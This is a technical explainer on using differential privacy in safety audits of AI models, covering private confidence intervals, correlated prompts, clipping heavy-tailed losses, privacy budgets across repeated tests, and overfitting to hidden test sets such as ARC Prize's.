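Karwa and Vadhan argue that private intervals should be too wide rather than too narrow at every sample size. They cite earlier research on the blood thinner warfarin, in which naive use of differential privacy would have led to unsafe doses. Their simplest method takes the ordinary interval and adds a margin that the Laplace noise rarely exceeds. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each part, the interval around the hospital's 12.4% would be ± 5.5 percentage points instead of ± 3.8. The sampling part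 still assumes a normal distribution, so this doesn't fix the problem near zero. Their more elaborate methods handle data with no fixed bounds, but *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2020) quotes their warning that they had not optimised these for practical use.

For a 0/1 loss, a Bayesian interval is a better choice. Kao and Reiter (2025), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*, compared five kinds of interval in simulations and preferred the Bayesian ones. The calculation starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. For each rate, it adds up the probabilities of all the possible exact counts, weighting each by the chance that the noise turned that count into the published figure. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. Calculating it requires only the published figure, n and epsilon, so it causes no further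 privacy loss.

At epsilon = 0.1, these intervals were on average 44 to 56 percentage points wide for 100 records, depending on the true rate, and 7 to 8 points wide for 1,000. The simpler formula often gave impossible values. With 100 records, epsilon = 0.1 and a true rate of 10%, almost 90% of its intervals went below 0% or above 100%. Kao and Reiter also want the data holder to publish the noisy rate as it is, even if it is negative. Rounding it up to zero throws away information, which they expect would widen the intervals.

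Noise matters less when failures are common. *Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025) tested intervals for the ratio of two rates, such as the failure rates for two groups of patients. With expected counts of 50 to 100, a cautious private interval at epsilon = 1 was about 20% wider than the ordinary one. Gaussian noise did worse than Laplace noise on samples this small, and *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) also found that it gave wider intervals.

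### Near-duplicate prompts and repeated patients

A set of 300 prompts may contain far fewer than 300 independent tests. If it consists of 30 requests, each in ten wordings, a model that fails on one wording will probably fail on others. Statisticians measure this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ the correlation between results within a family. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. Kaur notes that even a correlation of 0.1 in families of 25 leaves only 29% of the nominal size. In real tests of Anthropic models, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

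The privacy loss also rises, as it does when one patient supplies several records. Hiding all ten wordings of a request takes as much noise as a test set of 30 items would need. The table shows both effects, in percentage points, for a failure rate of 20% and epsilon = 1 per request.

| Correlation within families | Sampling error | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
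| 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.7 |

The total error for 300 unrelated prompts would be 2.4 points. Differential privacy has to cover the worst case, in which one request changes all ten results, so the noise is the same in every row even if the model's answers to the ten wordings are unrelated.

Deleting the duplicates wouldn't help here. Keeping one wording per request would leave a test set of 30 with a total error of 8.7 points, the same as in the bottom row. Keeping all ten wordings leaves the noise unchanged and can only reduce the sampling error.

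When families differ in size, the largest one determines how much noise the plain average needs. Suppose 270 prompts are unique and the other 30 are versions of one request. That request can move the plain average by 10 percentage points, so hiding it takes noise of 14 points. If the auditor instead treats each family as one record, as it can when sampling families, there are 271 records and the noise falls to 0.5 points. The published figure then gives each request equal weight, and the auditor should say so. The same method works for patients with several records.

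The auditor has to assign each prompt to a family without comparing it to other prompts, for example by using its source. Software that groups prompts by similarity could merge two families when a single prompt changes, and the noise would then be too small.

When a test samples several responses to each prompt, the noise should be based on the number of prompts. Kaur describes a test in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all. Replacing one prompt can change all five of its responses, so a failure rate over responses has a sensitivity of 5/1,640, or 1/328. An auditor who treated the 1,640 responses as separate records would add only a fifth of the noise required.

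Duplicates also weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. If all ten wordings of a request succeed or fail together, zero failures in 300 prompts rules out only failure rates above 9.5%, instead of those above 0.99%. Miller's correction for related questions uses the individual results, so the auditor cannot publish its exact value alongside a private score. But with 30 families of equal size, the sampling variance cannot exceed r(1 − r)/30, whatever the correlation. The auditor can substitute the noisy rate for r without any further loss of privacy, although the resulting interval is wider.

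## Losses with rare extreme values

One record can change a failure rate over n records by at most 1/n, which has kept the noise manageable so far. An auditor may also want to publish averages that have no such limit, such as the average log-loss, damage an agent's mistakes would have caused, or time or money it spent on a task. These losses can be heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values contribute much of the average.

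The best recent evidence of rare extreme values concerns cost and time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed eight models that each attempted the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times. Token use had a heavy right tail. The task that used the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the task that used the fewest, and token use could differ by a factor of 30 between two runs of the same task. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median work step took about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one step in a thousand took more than 45 minutes.

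The evidence on log-losses and damage estimates is much thinner. Log-loss has no maximum, which made the attack with planted predictions possible, but a loss without a maximum is not necessarily heavy-tailed. If a model's probabilities for yes/no labels are well calibrated, it gives the true label a probability below 1 in 1,000 at most once in 1,000 records, so its log-loss rarely exceeds 6.9. An overconfident model can exceed that far more often. Damage estimates could plausibly vary by orders of magnitude, but that is a guess until auditors publish some.

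### Clipping and its bias

If a test set of 200 records has a loss of 0.5 on 198 of them and 40 on each of the other two, the mean is 0.895, and the two extreme records contribute almost half of it. If the auditor clips losses at 5, the mean falls to 0.545, and the Laplace noise at epsilon = 1 has scale 5/200, or 0.025. Clipping at 40 leaves every loss unchanged but raises the noise scale to 0.2.

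The table compares four bounds. The total error combines the bias with the standard deviation of the noise and leaves out sampling error.

| Bound | Mean after clipping | Bias | Total error, ε = 1 | Total error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.395 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.545 | −0.350 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.695 | −0.200 | 0.24 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 0.895 | 0 | 0.28 | 2.83 |

At epsilon = 1, the best bound is about 27, with a total error of 0.23. At epsilon = 0.1, the best bound is about 0.8, which removes nearly everything that made the two records extreme.

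*Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple rule for choosing the bound when estimating a total. Raising the bound by one unit adds 1/ε to the expected size of the noise and reduces the bias by one unit for every record still above the bound. The auditor should therefore stop raising it when about 1/ε records remain above it, regardless of how far above they are. The rule minimises an upper limit on the average absolute error instead of the squared error used in the table, so its bounds differ slightly from the table's. It gives 40 at ε = 1 and 0.5 at ε = 0.1.

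Because losses cannot be negative, clipping from above can only lower the average, so a clipped mean makes the model look safer than it is. An error bar that covers only the noise leaves out this bias. With a bound of 5 and epsilon = 1, a typical 95% interval would run from 0.47 to 0.62, well below 0.895. *Unbiased Statistical Estimation and Valid Confidence Intervals Under Differential Privacy* (2021) gives a similar example for a regression coefficient. With only 1% of the data clipped, the estimates from repeated simulations did not overlap with those from unclipped data.

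### How the best bound grows with the test set

The right bound depends on how heavy the tail is, which statisticians often describe by the number of finite moments. The k-th moment is the average of the k-th power of the loss, and more finite moments mean a lighter tail. We assume the loss is measured in units in which its k-th moment is at most 1, for some k of at least 2.

For any loss ℓ above the bound B, ℓ is at most ℓ^k / B^(k−1). Averaging over the population, the bias from clipping is therefore at most 1/B^(k−1). The noise has scale B/(nε). The two are equal when

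B = (nε)^(1/k),

and each is then (nε)^(−(k−1)/k). With k = 2, a test set 100 times as large calls for a bound ten times as high. The share of losses above this B is at most 1/B^k, or 1/(nε), so the auditor expects to clip at most 1/ε records, in line with the rule for totals.

Setting the error equal to a target α and solving for n gives 1/(ε · α^(k/(k−1))) records. Kamath, Singhal and Ullman (2021), in *Private Mean Estimation of Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, prove that this is essentially the best any private method can do. Including sampling error, the number of records needed is of order

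1/α² + 1/(α^(k/(k−1)) · ε),

plus a smaller term for finding the rough location of the mean if nobody knows it. Without privacy, the order is 1/α² for every k from 2 upwards. The table gives both terms for α = 0.1.

| Losses | Sampling term | Privacy term, ε = 1 | Privacy term, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finite moments (k = 2) | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Four finite moments (k = 4) | 100 | 22 | 215 |
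| Bounded | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The formula omits constant factors, so these numbers are useful for comparing the rows but not for planning a test set. At epsilon = 0.1, the two terms add up to 1,100 for k = 2 and 200 for bounded losses.

For a failure rate, the privacy error shrinks faster than the sampling error, so a large enough test set makes it negligible. With k = 2, however, the privacy error shrinks as 1/√(nε), the same rate in n as the sampling error. At ε = 0.1, it is therefore about three times the sampling error, ignoring constants, no matter how many records the auditor collects.

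The proof that no method can avoid this uses two populations. In the first, every loss is 0. In the second, each loss is τ with probability p and 0 otherwise, where pτ = α, so the means differ by α. The k-th moment stays within its limit as long as p is at least α^(k/(k−1)). For k = 2 and α = 0.1, this allows a loss of 10 on 1% of the records.

A test set of n records from the second population differs from an all-zero test set in about pn records. Changing that many records multiplies the probability of any result by at most exp(pnε), so a private method can tell the two populations apart only if pn is around 1/ε or more. At ε = 0.1, this requires about ten extreme records and a test set of 1,000. Without privacy, a single extreme record would be enough. Allowing even a fairly large δ does not help.

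Demanding more certainty raises the requirement further. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) proves lower bounds for estimates that must be accurate with high probability. Lowering the permitted chance of failure from 10% to 0.1% triples even the part of the bound unrelated to privacy.

Much of the drop in accuracy comes from protecting the worst case. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) compares estimators that must be stable on average when one record changes with those that must be stable for every possible change. For heavy-tailed data, estimators can meet the average requirement and still achieve the best non-private rate, but they can't achieve it with the same level of worst-case stability. Average stability is still a poor substitute for differential privacy in an audit, because the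 patients with extreme losses are the easiest to single out.

### Bias, accuracy and privacy

If 25 hospitals with similar patients each publish a clipped mean, averaging the results cuts the noise to a fifth but leaves the bias from clipping unchanged. An auditor whose results will be combined with others might therefore accept more noise in return for less bias.

Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation*, prove how much noise this takes. They consider private methods that must work for every distribution with a variance of at most 1. If the bias may never exceed β, and delta is very small, the worst-case mean squared error is at least a constant times

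1/n + β² + 1/(n²ε²β²).

A clipped mean with Laplace noise achieves this up to a constant, so no method can have low bias, low error and strong privacy for all these distributions. With 1,000 records and epsilon = 1, the last two terms balance at a bias of about 0.03. Reducing the bias tenfold raises the error due to privacy tenfold, to about 0.3. If higher moments are finite, the tradeoff is milder but remains.

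The paper illustrates the tradeoff with the 2011 salaries of 259,043 University of California employees. The highest salary was almost $2.9 million. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 500 salaries and looked for the bound that gave the most accurate private mean.

| Epsilon | Best bound | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $51,020 | $14,909 | $14,408 | $20,733 |
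| 0.1 | $167,347 | $2,565 | $4,964 | $5,587 |
| 1 | $299,184 | $708 | $2,343 | $2,448 |
| 4 | $376,735 | $349 | $2,283 | $2,309 |

Even at epsilon = 4, the best bound was 13% of the highest salary. The researchers found these bounds from the full data, which an auditor could not do without using up privacy budget.

Symmetric distributions are an exception, because the auditor can privately find a rough centre and then clip at equal distances on either side of it. Errors in the rough centre are as likely to push the result up as down, so the bias cancels. This requires a delta above zero, since unbiased estimation with delta = 0 is impossible even for normally distributed data. Replacing all n records can change the average size of the output by a factor of at most exp(nε), so the average size stays bounded, whereas an unbiased estimate would have to follow the true mean however far it moved.

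Safety losses are unlikely to be symmetric. Most are zero or close to it, and a few may be very large, but none can be as far below the mean as the largest are above it.

A second way to remove the bias uses delta directly. The auditor publishes the clipped mean and, very rarely, adds a magnified correction from one randomly chosen record. In the 200-record example, with a bound of 5 and a delta of one in a million, the correction would be 175,000 about once in 500,000 audits and zero otherwise. The results would be correct on average over many audits, but no single result would be usable.

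### Choosing the bound without exposing the records

Setting the bound at the largest loss in the test set breaks the privacy guarantee, because the noise scale then depends on a single record. In a test set of 200 records with one loss of 40 and the rest 0.5, the auditor would clip at 40 and add noise of scale 0.2. If that one loss had also been 0.5, the bound would have been 0.5 and the noise scale 0.0025. A published mean of 1.2 would be unremarkable with the extreme loss but practically impossible without it. The probability densities at 1.2 differ by a factor of about exp(273), while the auditor promised a factor of at most exp(1). Publishing the bound itself would reveal the extreme loss even more directly.

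The safest choice is a bound on the loss that is fixed before the test. A cap on an agent's spending or running time provides such a bound. For log-loss, the auditor can announce that it will treat any probability below 1% as 1%, which limits the loss to 4.6. Results on a public benchmark can also guide the choice, because they do not depend on the confidential records.

If the auditor chooses the clipping bound from the confidential data, it has to spend part of its epsilon on that choice. In the method of Kamath, Singhal and Ullman, the auditor divides the possible range of losses into equal intervals, adds noise to the number of records in each, picks the interval with the highest noisy count and widens it on both sides. It then clips the losses in a separate part of the data to the widened interval. The auditor must know in advance how many moments of the losses are finite and how large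 they are.

In another method, the auditor tries candidate bounds in increasing order. For each bound, the auditor counts the records with losses above it, adds noise to the count, and stops if the result is below a noisy target. The privacy loss does not grow with the number of candidates, because the auditor reveals only where it stopped. But the ideal target is about 1/ε records, and the noise in the count is at least that large. If the auditor uses half of a total ε of 1 for the search and divides that half equally between the target and the counts, each gets noise with a scale of four records. The auditor then cannot reliably distinguish two extreme losses from none.

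Clipping at a fixed percentile instead does not solve the problem in general. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (Joseph and Kulesza, 2026) tested this on ten datasets, mostly of internet activity, in which each person contributes a long list of numbers, such as hours spent on each game. The share of people below the best clipping bound ranged from under 1% to 99% across the datasets. Clipping at the 99th percentile produced as much as 137 times the squared error of clipping at the best bound.

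Their own method also considers whether the people above the bound resemble one another. It adds up the directions of their lists, ignoring the sizes, and stops raising the bound when the length of this sum falls to a set threshold. If the people above the bound have little in common, the sum is shorter and the method clips more. When each record has a single non-negative loss, every direction is the same, so the method only counts the records above the bound. Its squared error was never more than 1.32 times the best possible. The smallest of the ten datasets had 2,293 people, so the results are weak evidence about a test set of 300.

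### Subsampling and the tail

Drawing a secret subsample does not make the tail lighter. A random sample of 20 of the 200 records misses both extreme records 81% of the time, and its mean is then 0.5. If it includes one of them, the mean is 2.475. The sample mean averages 0.895 over many draws, but the auditor draws only one sample. Even a sample of 100 misses both extreme records about a quarter of the time.

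Amplification doesn't make up for this. It allows a larger epsilon for the sample, but the number of records times epsilon never rises, as proved earlier for Laplace noise. The privacy error depends on this product, so choosing a new bound for the sample doesn't help either.

### Newer estimators

Research since 2025 has mostly made private means easier to compute and less dependent on good guesses. In *Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean*, Ramsay and Spicker (2025) use half the data to estimate a very low and a very high quantile privately. They then clip the other half to that range, average it and add noise. The method needs only two finite moments, tolerates loose initial bounds, and did well against other private means in their simulations. They designed it for small samples, but at 95% confidence the conditions for their theoretical guarantee cannot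 hold with fewer than about 965 records.

*Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation* (2026) introduces the "balloon mean" for estimating several averages at once. The method repeatedly clips records according to their distance from the centre, relative to the spread of the data. It achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the data have two finite moments. It also resists outliers planted by an adversary. This resistance is useful when extreme values are errors, but in a damage estimate they may be the most important finding.

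*Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) covers the case where each person contributes m records. The heavy-tailed term in the number of people needed falls in proportion to m, but its dependence on α stays the same. This reduction requires the m records to be independent, so ten rewordings of one request would not provide it.

Other methods correct the bias from clipping afterwards. Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy-Protected Data*, divide the data into groups, compute an estimate for each and clip these estimates. They then publish the average of the clipped estimates and the share of estimates that were clipped, adding noise to both. Assuming that the group estimates follow a normal distribution, they can work out from these two figures what the average would have been without clipping.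 In their simulations, this removed almost all the bias.

The normality assumption fails in the 200-record example. If the records were split into ten groups of 20, at least eight groups would have a mean of exactly 0.5, while a group with one extreme record would have a mean of 2.475. *Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap* (2025) instead corrects the bias by simulating the whole private procedure, including the clipping. This method also assumes a family of distributions for the data, and clipping removes most of the evidence about whether the assumed tail is right.

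### Publishing something other than the mean

An auditor's simplest alternative to estimating an unbounded mean is to estimate the share of records whose loss exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. This share is the mean of a 0/1 loss, so the estimate needs no clipping and has no bias.

Private quantiles describe typical losses well. In the example, the median and the 95th percentile are both 0.5, and the same search over rising candidates can estimate them. The exact 99th percentile is also 0.5, so it doesn't reflect the two extreme losses. To capture them, the auditor would need a higher quantile, but the noise is larger than the number of records that far into the tail.

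A private distribution function gives the share of losses at or below each of many thresholds. In *Differentially Private Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Barczewski, Mawass and Ramon (2025) arrange the noise in a binary tree, so neighbouring thresholds share some of it. With N thresholds, the noise in each count has a variance of 2(L + 1)³/ε², where L is log₂ N rounded up. At ε = 1 and 1,000 thresholds, its standard deviation is about 52 records, compared with about 1,400 if the auditor splits ε equally among the thresholds. Readers can also look up any quantile from the published function without further loss of privacy.

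Barczewski and colleagues let the thresholds run from the smallest value in the data to the largest. If an auditor did this, the last threshold would reveal the worst loss exactly, so the auditor has to fix both ends in advance.

The auditor can also publish a clipped mean together with a noisy estimate of the share of records that were clipped, dividing epsilon between the two. Readers can tell from the share that the mean is too low, but not by how much. The table shows these options applied to the 200 records, with a total epsilon of 1.

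| Published figure | Value before noise | Standard deviation of the noise | What it hides about the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, clipped at 5 | 0.545 | 0.035 | That any loss exceeded 5 |
| Share of losses above 5 | 1% | 0.7 points | Whether those losses were 6 or 6,000 |
| 95th percentile | 0.5 | Negligible here | Everything in the top 5% |
| Distribution function, 16 thresholds | 99% at or below 5 | 7.9 points | Whether there is a tail at all |
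| Clipped mean and share above 5, with half of epsilon each | 0.545 and 1% | 0.071 and 1.4 points | The size of the extreme losses, and often their existence |

With 10,000 records, the noise in the distribution function would fall to 0.16 points, and a 1% tail would be easy to see. With 200 records, the share of losses above a threshold is the most informative figure for a reader worried about extreme losses, provided the threshold marks a level of harm that matters. Using several thresholds would give the reader more information about severity, but the auditor would have to divide epsilon among them.

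Readers cannot reliably learn from any of these figures whether the worst loss was 40 or 40,000, because that depends on a single record. An auditor who thinks the public needs to know the worst loss has to disclose it outside the privacy guarantee, as with a single catastrophic failure.

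## How many results can one test set yield?

An auditor usually wants to publish several results from the same records, such as scores for different models, a repeat test after an update, or failure rates for different groups of patients. Each result can reveal a little more about the same 300 people, so the auditor has to divide a fixed total epsilon, the privacy budget, among the results.

### How privacy loss adds up

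Suppose the auditor publishes k results with guarantees ε₁, ε₂ and so on up to εₖ. The probability of the whole series is the probability of the first result, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Replacing one record changes each factor by at most exp(εᵢ), so it changes the product by at most

exp(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ).

The epsilons therefore add up, and so do the deltas, a rule called basic composition. The rule still holds when someone chooses each test after seeing the earlier results, as a developer does when adjusting a model in response to a score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) relies on this property.

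If the auditor scores 50 models on the 300 patients with a total epsilon of 1, each score gets an epsilon of 0.02. The Laplace noise then has scale 1/(300 × 0.02), or 0.167, and a standard deviation of almost 24 percentage points.

Gaussian noise grows more slowly because it depends on the Euclidean length of the changes one patient can cause, here √50/300, instead of their sum, 50/300. This smaller amount of noise is enough because some noisy results will favour one of two neighbouring datasets and some the other, so much of the evidence about which dataset was used cancels out. Occasionally most of the evidence favours the same dataset, and delta allows for those cases.

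The table uses the simple formula for Gaussian noise with a delta of 0.00001.

| Models scored on 300 records | Scale of Laplace noise | Standard deviation, Laplace | Standard deviation, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| 50 | 0.167 | 0.236 | 0.114 |
| 200 | 0.667 | 0.943 | 0.228 |

The formula overestimates the noise needed. An exact calculation lowers it for 50 models from 0.114 to 0.088, which is still far too much to tell a model that fails on 12% of patients from one that fails on 20%. To reduce the noise to one percentage point for 50 models, the auditor would need about 3,400 records by the simple Gaussian formula, or 7,100 with Laplace noise.

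The auditor could instead give each model its own block of six patients, fixing the blocks without looking at the records. Each patient then affects only one score, so every score can use the full epsilon of 1. But changing one of the six patients can move a failure rate by 1/6, so the Laplace noise again has scale 0.167. The two plans always need the same Laplace noise, because splitting either the records or epsilon k ways multiplies the noise scale by k.

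The blocks also have a larger sampling error. For a true failure rate of 20%, the error is 16 percentage points with six patients and 2.3 with 300, so one model may score better than another only because its six cases were easier. The blocks also lose the advantage of Gaussian noise, which would have a standard deviation of 0.81 by the simple formula.

If readers only need to know which model did best, the auditor can add Laplace noise of scale 2/(nε), here 0.0067, to each of the 50 failure rates and publish only the name of the model with the lowest noisy rate. This satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1 regardless of the number of models. The named model's failure rate on the test set will usually be within about three percentage points of the lowest.

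### Overlapping groups and separate categories

The total privacy loss from a set of results depends on how many of them each record can affect. Suppose a set of 300 hazardous prompts has ten public categories of 30 prompts each, and the auditor reports one model's failure rate in every category. Each prompt affects only one rate, so the auditor can use an epsilon of 1 for each rate and the total epsilon is still 1. The noise in each rate then has a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. Dividing the epsilon of 1 among the ten rates would unnecessarily make the noise ten times as large.

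The auditor can also add up the ten noisy counts to get an overall failure rate without any further loss of privacy. The noise in that rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 0.47 if the auditor had used the whole privacy budget on the overall rate.

This works only if the categories are public. If a record's category is confidential, replacing the record can remove a failure from one category and add one to another. Two results then change, so the total epsilon is 2.

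When an auditor breaks down results for the same patients by age, sex and diagnosis, each patient affects three results, one in each breakdown. The auditor can therefore give each breakdown a third of epsilon, no matter how many groups it contains.

### Dividing epsilon when the developer can respond

When results overlap, the auditor must choose which figures will be most accurate, and a developer who knows the choice may neglect the harms measured by the noisiest figures. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the developer knows how the regulator will divide its follow-up work and epsilon among harms, and chooses its safety effort to minimise the cost of that effort plus its exposure to the audit. The exposure for each harm is the amount of harm left, times the share of follow-up given to that harm, times a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the harm's epsilon.

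In their example with three equally large harms, the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. The table gives the full figures for a total epsilon of 3.

| | Equal treatment | Priority for the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up | 33% each | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Epsilon | 1 each | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Harm the developer leaves | 84% each | 69%, 95%, 95% |
| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
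| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The regulator tries to minimise the observability gap, which weights each remaining harm by its importance and by how poorly the audit observes it. The gap is not an estimate of undetected harm. Giving priority to the first harm lowers the gap by 17%, even though the developer neglects the other two. This result depends on the weights. If all three harms mattered equally, the same policy would raise the total remaining harm from 2.51 to 2.59.

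Burnat and Davidson prove only for a narrow case that the developer's response makes the gap larger than it would be if the developer divided its effort equally. In that case, there are two equally large harms, extra effort has diminishing returns of a particular form, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The developer spends its whole safety budget and puts some effort into addressing each harm, and the harm that the audit observes less well carries at least as much weight in the gap as the other. In other cases, the gap can be larger or smaller than under an equal division.

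They also show that giving each harm attention in proportion to its size can be a mistake. In their counterexample, two harms are equally large and important, but the first statistic becomes informative at a lower epsilon than the second. Moving some epsilon from the first statistic to the second reduces the gap.

Their method searches for a better allocation by predicting how the developer would respond to small changes. In simulations where all harms mattered equally, it reduced the gap by 5–14% compared with equal treatment. When some harms mattered more than others, it reduced the gap by 20–44% compared with equal treatment and beat an allocation based on importance alone by 13–20%. At the smallest privacy budget they tested, the methods performed about equally well.

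These gains come from simulated developers, and no evidence yet shows that real ones respond this way. The model also covers only one round of auditing and assumes basic composition, so it leaves out disjoint groups and amplification by subsampling. If the hazard categories were public, the auditor would not have to divide epsilon among them, which would remove part of the problem. The developer could still neglect categories with few prompts, where the noise is larger, or categories that get little follow-up.

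### Rotating the test records

An auditor who tests 50 versions of a model over several years could use a different secret subset of patients each time. With Poisson sampling at a rate of 1/50, each version would be tested on about six patients. But by chance, about 36% of the patients would never be selected, while others would be selected several times.

Random allocation avoids this by assigning each record to exactly k of the t rounds, chosen at random and independently of other records. If every round has a privacy guarantee of ε₀, the total privacy loss for any patient is at most kε₀, even if the whole schedule leaks. Poisson sampling has no such limit, because a patient's record could by chance be used in many rounds.

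Researchers developed random allocation mainly for private training. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) studied the case where each record is used in one round. They found that this method produced models about as good as those from ordinary shuffling, with privacy similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling in practical settings. But they had to estimate the privacy guarantee by simulation.

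Feldman and Shenfeld gave the first proofs in *Privacy amplification by random allocation* (2025). When each record is used in one round, epsilon is at most about 1.6 times its value under Poisson sampling at the same delta, and their numerical bounds were typically within 10% of the Poisson value. They also found that random allocation gives more accurate private estimates of a single average, because every record contributes the same number of times.

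Two papers from 2026 improved the calculation. *Efficient privacy loss accounting for subsampling and random allocation* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss instead of a summary of it. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) reports that the resulting bounds almost exactly match the simulations. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) finds that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings. Its faster method took 0.012 seconds on one training example and lowered the proven epsilon from 0.985 to 0.92 for the same noise.

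For the hospital, rotation is still worse than testing every version on all 300 patients. Suppose each patient is secretly assigned to one of 50 rounds, with a total epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001. By a rough calculation, this requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about one failure, or 17 percentage points in a round of six patients. If everyone knew the schedule, the figure would be 62 points. An exact calculation of the same kind gives only 8.8 points for the full set, which also has much less sampling error. As with a single release, the reason to subsample is to run fewer tests.

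Privacy also requires a minimum amount of noise. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) cites a result that no meaningful privacy is possible over M rounds if the noise is below 1/√(2 ln M) times the largest contribution of a record. For 50 failure counts, that minimum is 0.36 failures. With less noise, the round that contains a patient's failure tends to stand out from the others.

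Their own formula gives a guarantee for larger amounts of noise, but it is very conservative. For noise of one failure, epsilon = 0 and delta = 0.01, it requires about 1.14 million rounds and ten times as many records, whereas their approximation to the exact value implies that about 2,700 rounds would be enough.

Rotation also requires keeping secret how many patients served in each round, because that number varies at random. The dummy records that Feldman and colleagues use to hide batch sizes also work with random allocation. The auditor can divide the number of failures by the expected number of patients, six, instead of the actual number.

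### Overfitting to a hidden test set

Repeated testing can make scores misleading even when privacy is not a concern. Suppose 50 models all have a true failure rate of 12% and fail on patients independently of one another. On 300 patients, the luckiest model will have a measured failure rate of about 8%. A developer who keeps the version with the best score, adjusts it and tests again can keep exploiting chance features of the test set without seeing a record.

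The ARC Prize, a contest built on coloured-grid puzzles, ran into this problem. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) states that four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and reported on the order of 10,000 scores. The organisers considered overfitting a significant risk because each score could reveal a little about the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that participants could infer features of the hidden tasks from how their scores changed when they modified a submission. Neither report measures how much overfitting occurred.

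For the 2025 contest, the organisers replaced the 100 tasks with two hidden sets: 120 semi-private tasks for the scores shown during the competition and 120 private tasks for the final ranking (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Scores from one set can no longer help anyone tune a system to the other, except through features the two sets share. But the contest drew 15,154 entries, so the semi-private set may have produced more scores in one year than the old set did in all four contests. The two-set design was still in use in November 2026, when *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reported a semi-private score while the private scores were not yet available.

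*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also keeps two hidden sets and reduces the public set to a demonstration that deliberately leaves out some of the hidden sets' mechanics.

Differential privacy would not have been a practical way to protect the old test set. Protecting each of its 100 tasks across 10,000 scores, with a total epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, would have required adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of nearly 500 percentage points to each score. Reducing the noise to one point would have required about 48,000 tasks.

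*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) recommends refreshing test sets regularly by moving old private data into a shared set and eventually into training data, but notes that the evaluator may run out of private data. A hospital can't refresh its test set this way if its patients' records must never become public.

Limits on submissions are also hard to enforce. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a dental scan challenge, who accepted only each team's latest entry but later found identical scores from several accounts that seemed to belong to one group. A privacy budget avoids this problem if it covers every score from the test set, no matter who requests it.

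### Why privacy also keeps scores honest

A model that overfits does better on the test records than on new ones, so it must have adapted to those particular records. Differential privacy limits how far this can go. Suppose a developer builds a model using only published results with a total guarantee of ε, and the test records are independent draws from the population. If we replace one test record with a fresh one, the probability that the developer ends up with any given model changes by a factor of at most exp(ε). The model's expected loss on the original record can therefore differ by no more than this factor from its expected loss on a record that was never in the test set. Averaging over all the records gives

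exp(−ε) · R ≤ expected loss on the test set ≤ exp(ε) · R,

where R is the model's expected risk. At a risk of 12% and ε = 0.1, the expected failure rate on the test set lies between 10.9% and 13.3%. At ε = 1 the range is 4.4% to 32.6%, so a budget that gives reasonable privacy may promise little about overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into Thresholdout, a program that controls a developer's access to a hidden test set of n records. The developer also has a practice set, which they can use freely. Thresholdout starts with a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, the number of times it may report a result from the hidden set.

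1. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. The developer submits a model, and Thresholdout computes its failure rate on both sets.
3. It adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ to the threshold and checks whether the two rates differ by more than that.
4. If they don't, it returns the failure rate on the practice set.
5. If they do, it returns the failure rate on the hidden set with Laplace noise of scale σ, reduces B by one and draws new noise for the threshold as in step 1.
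6. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

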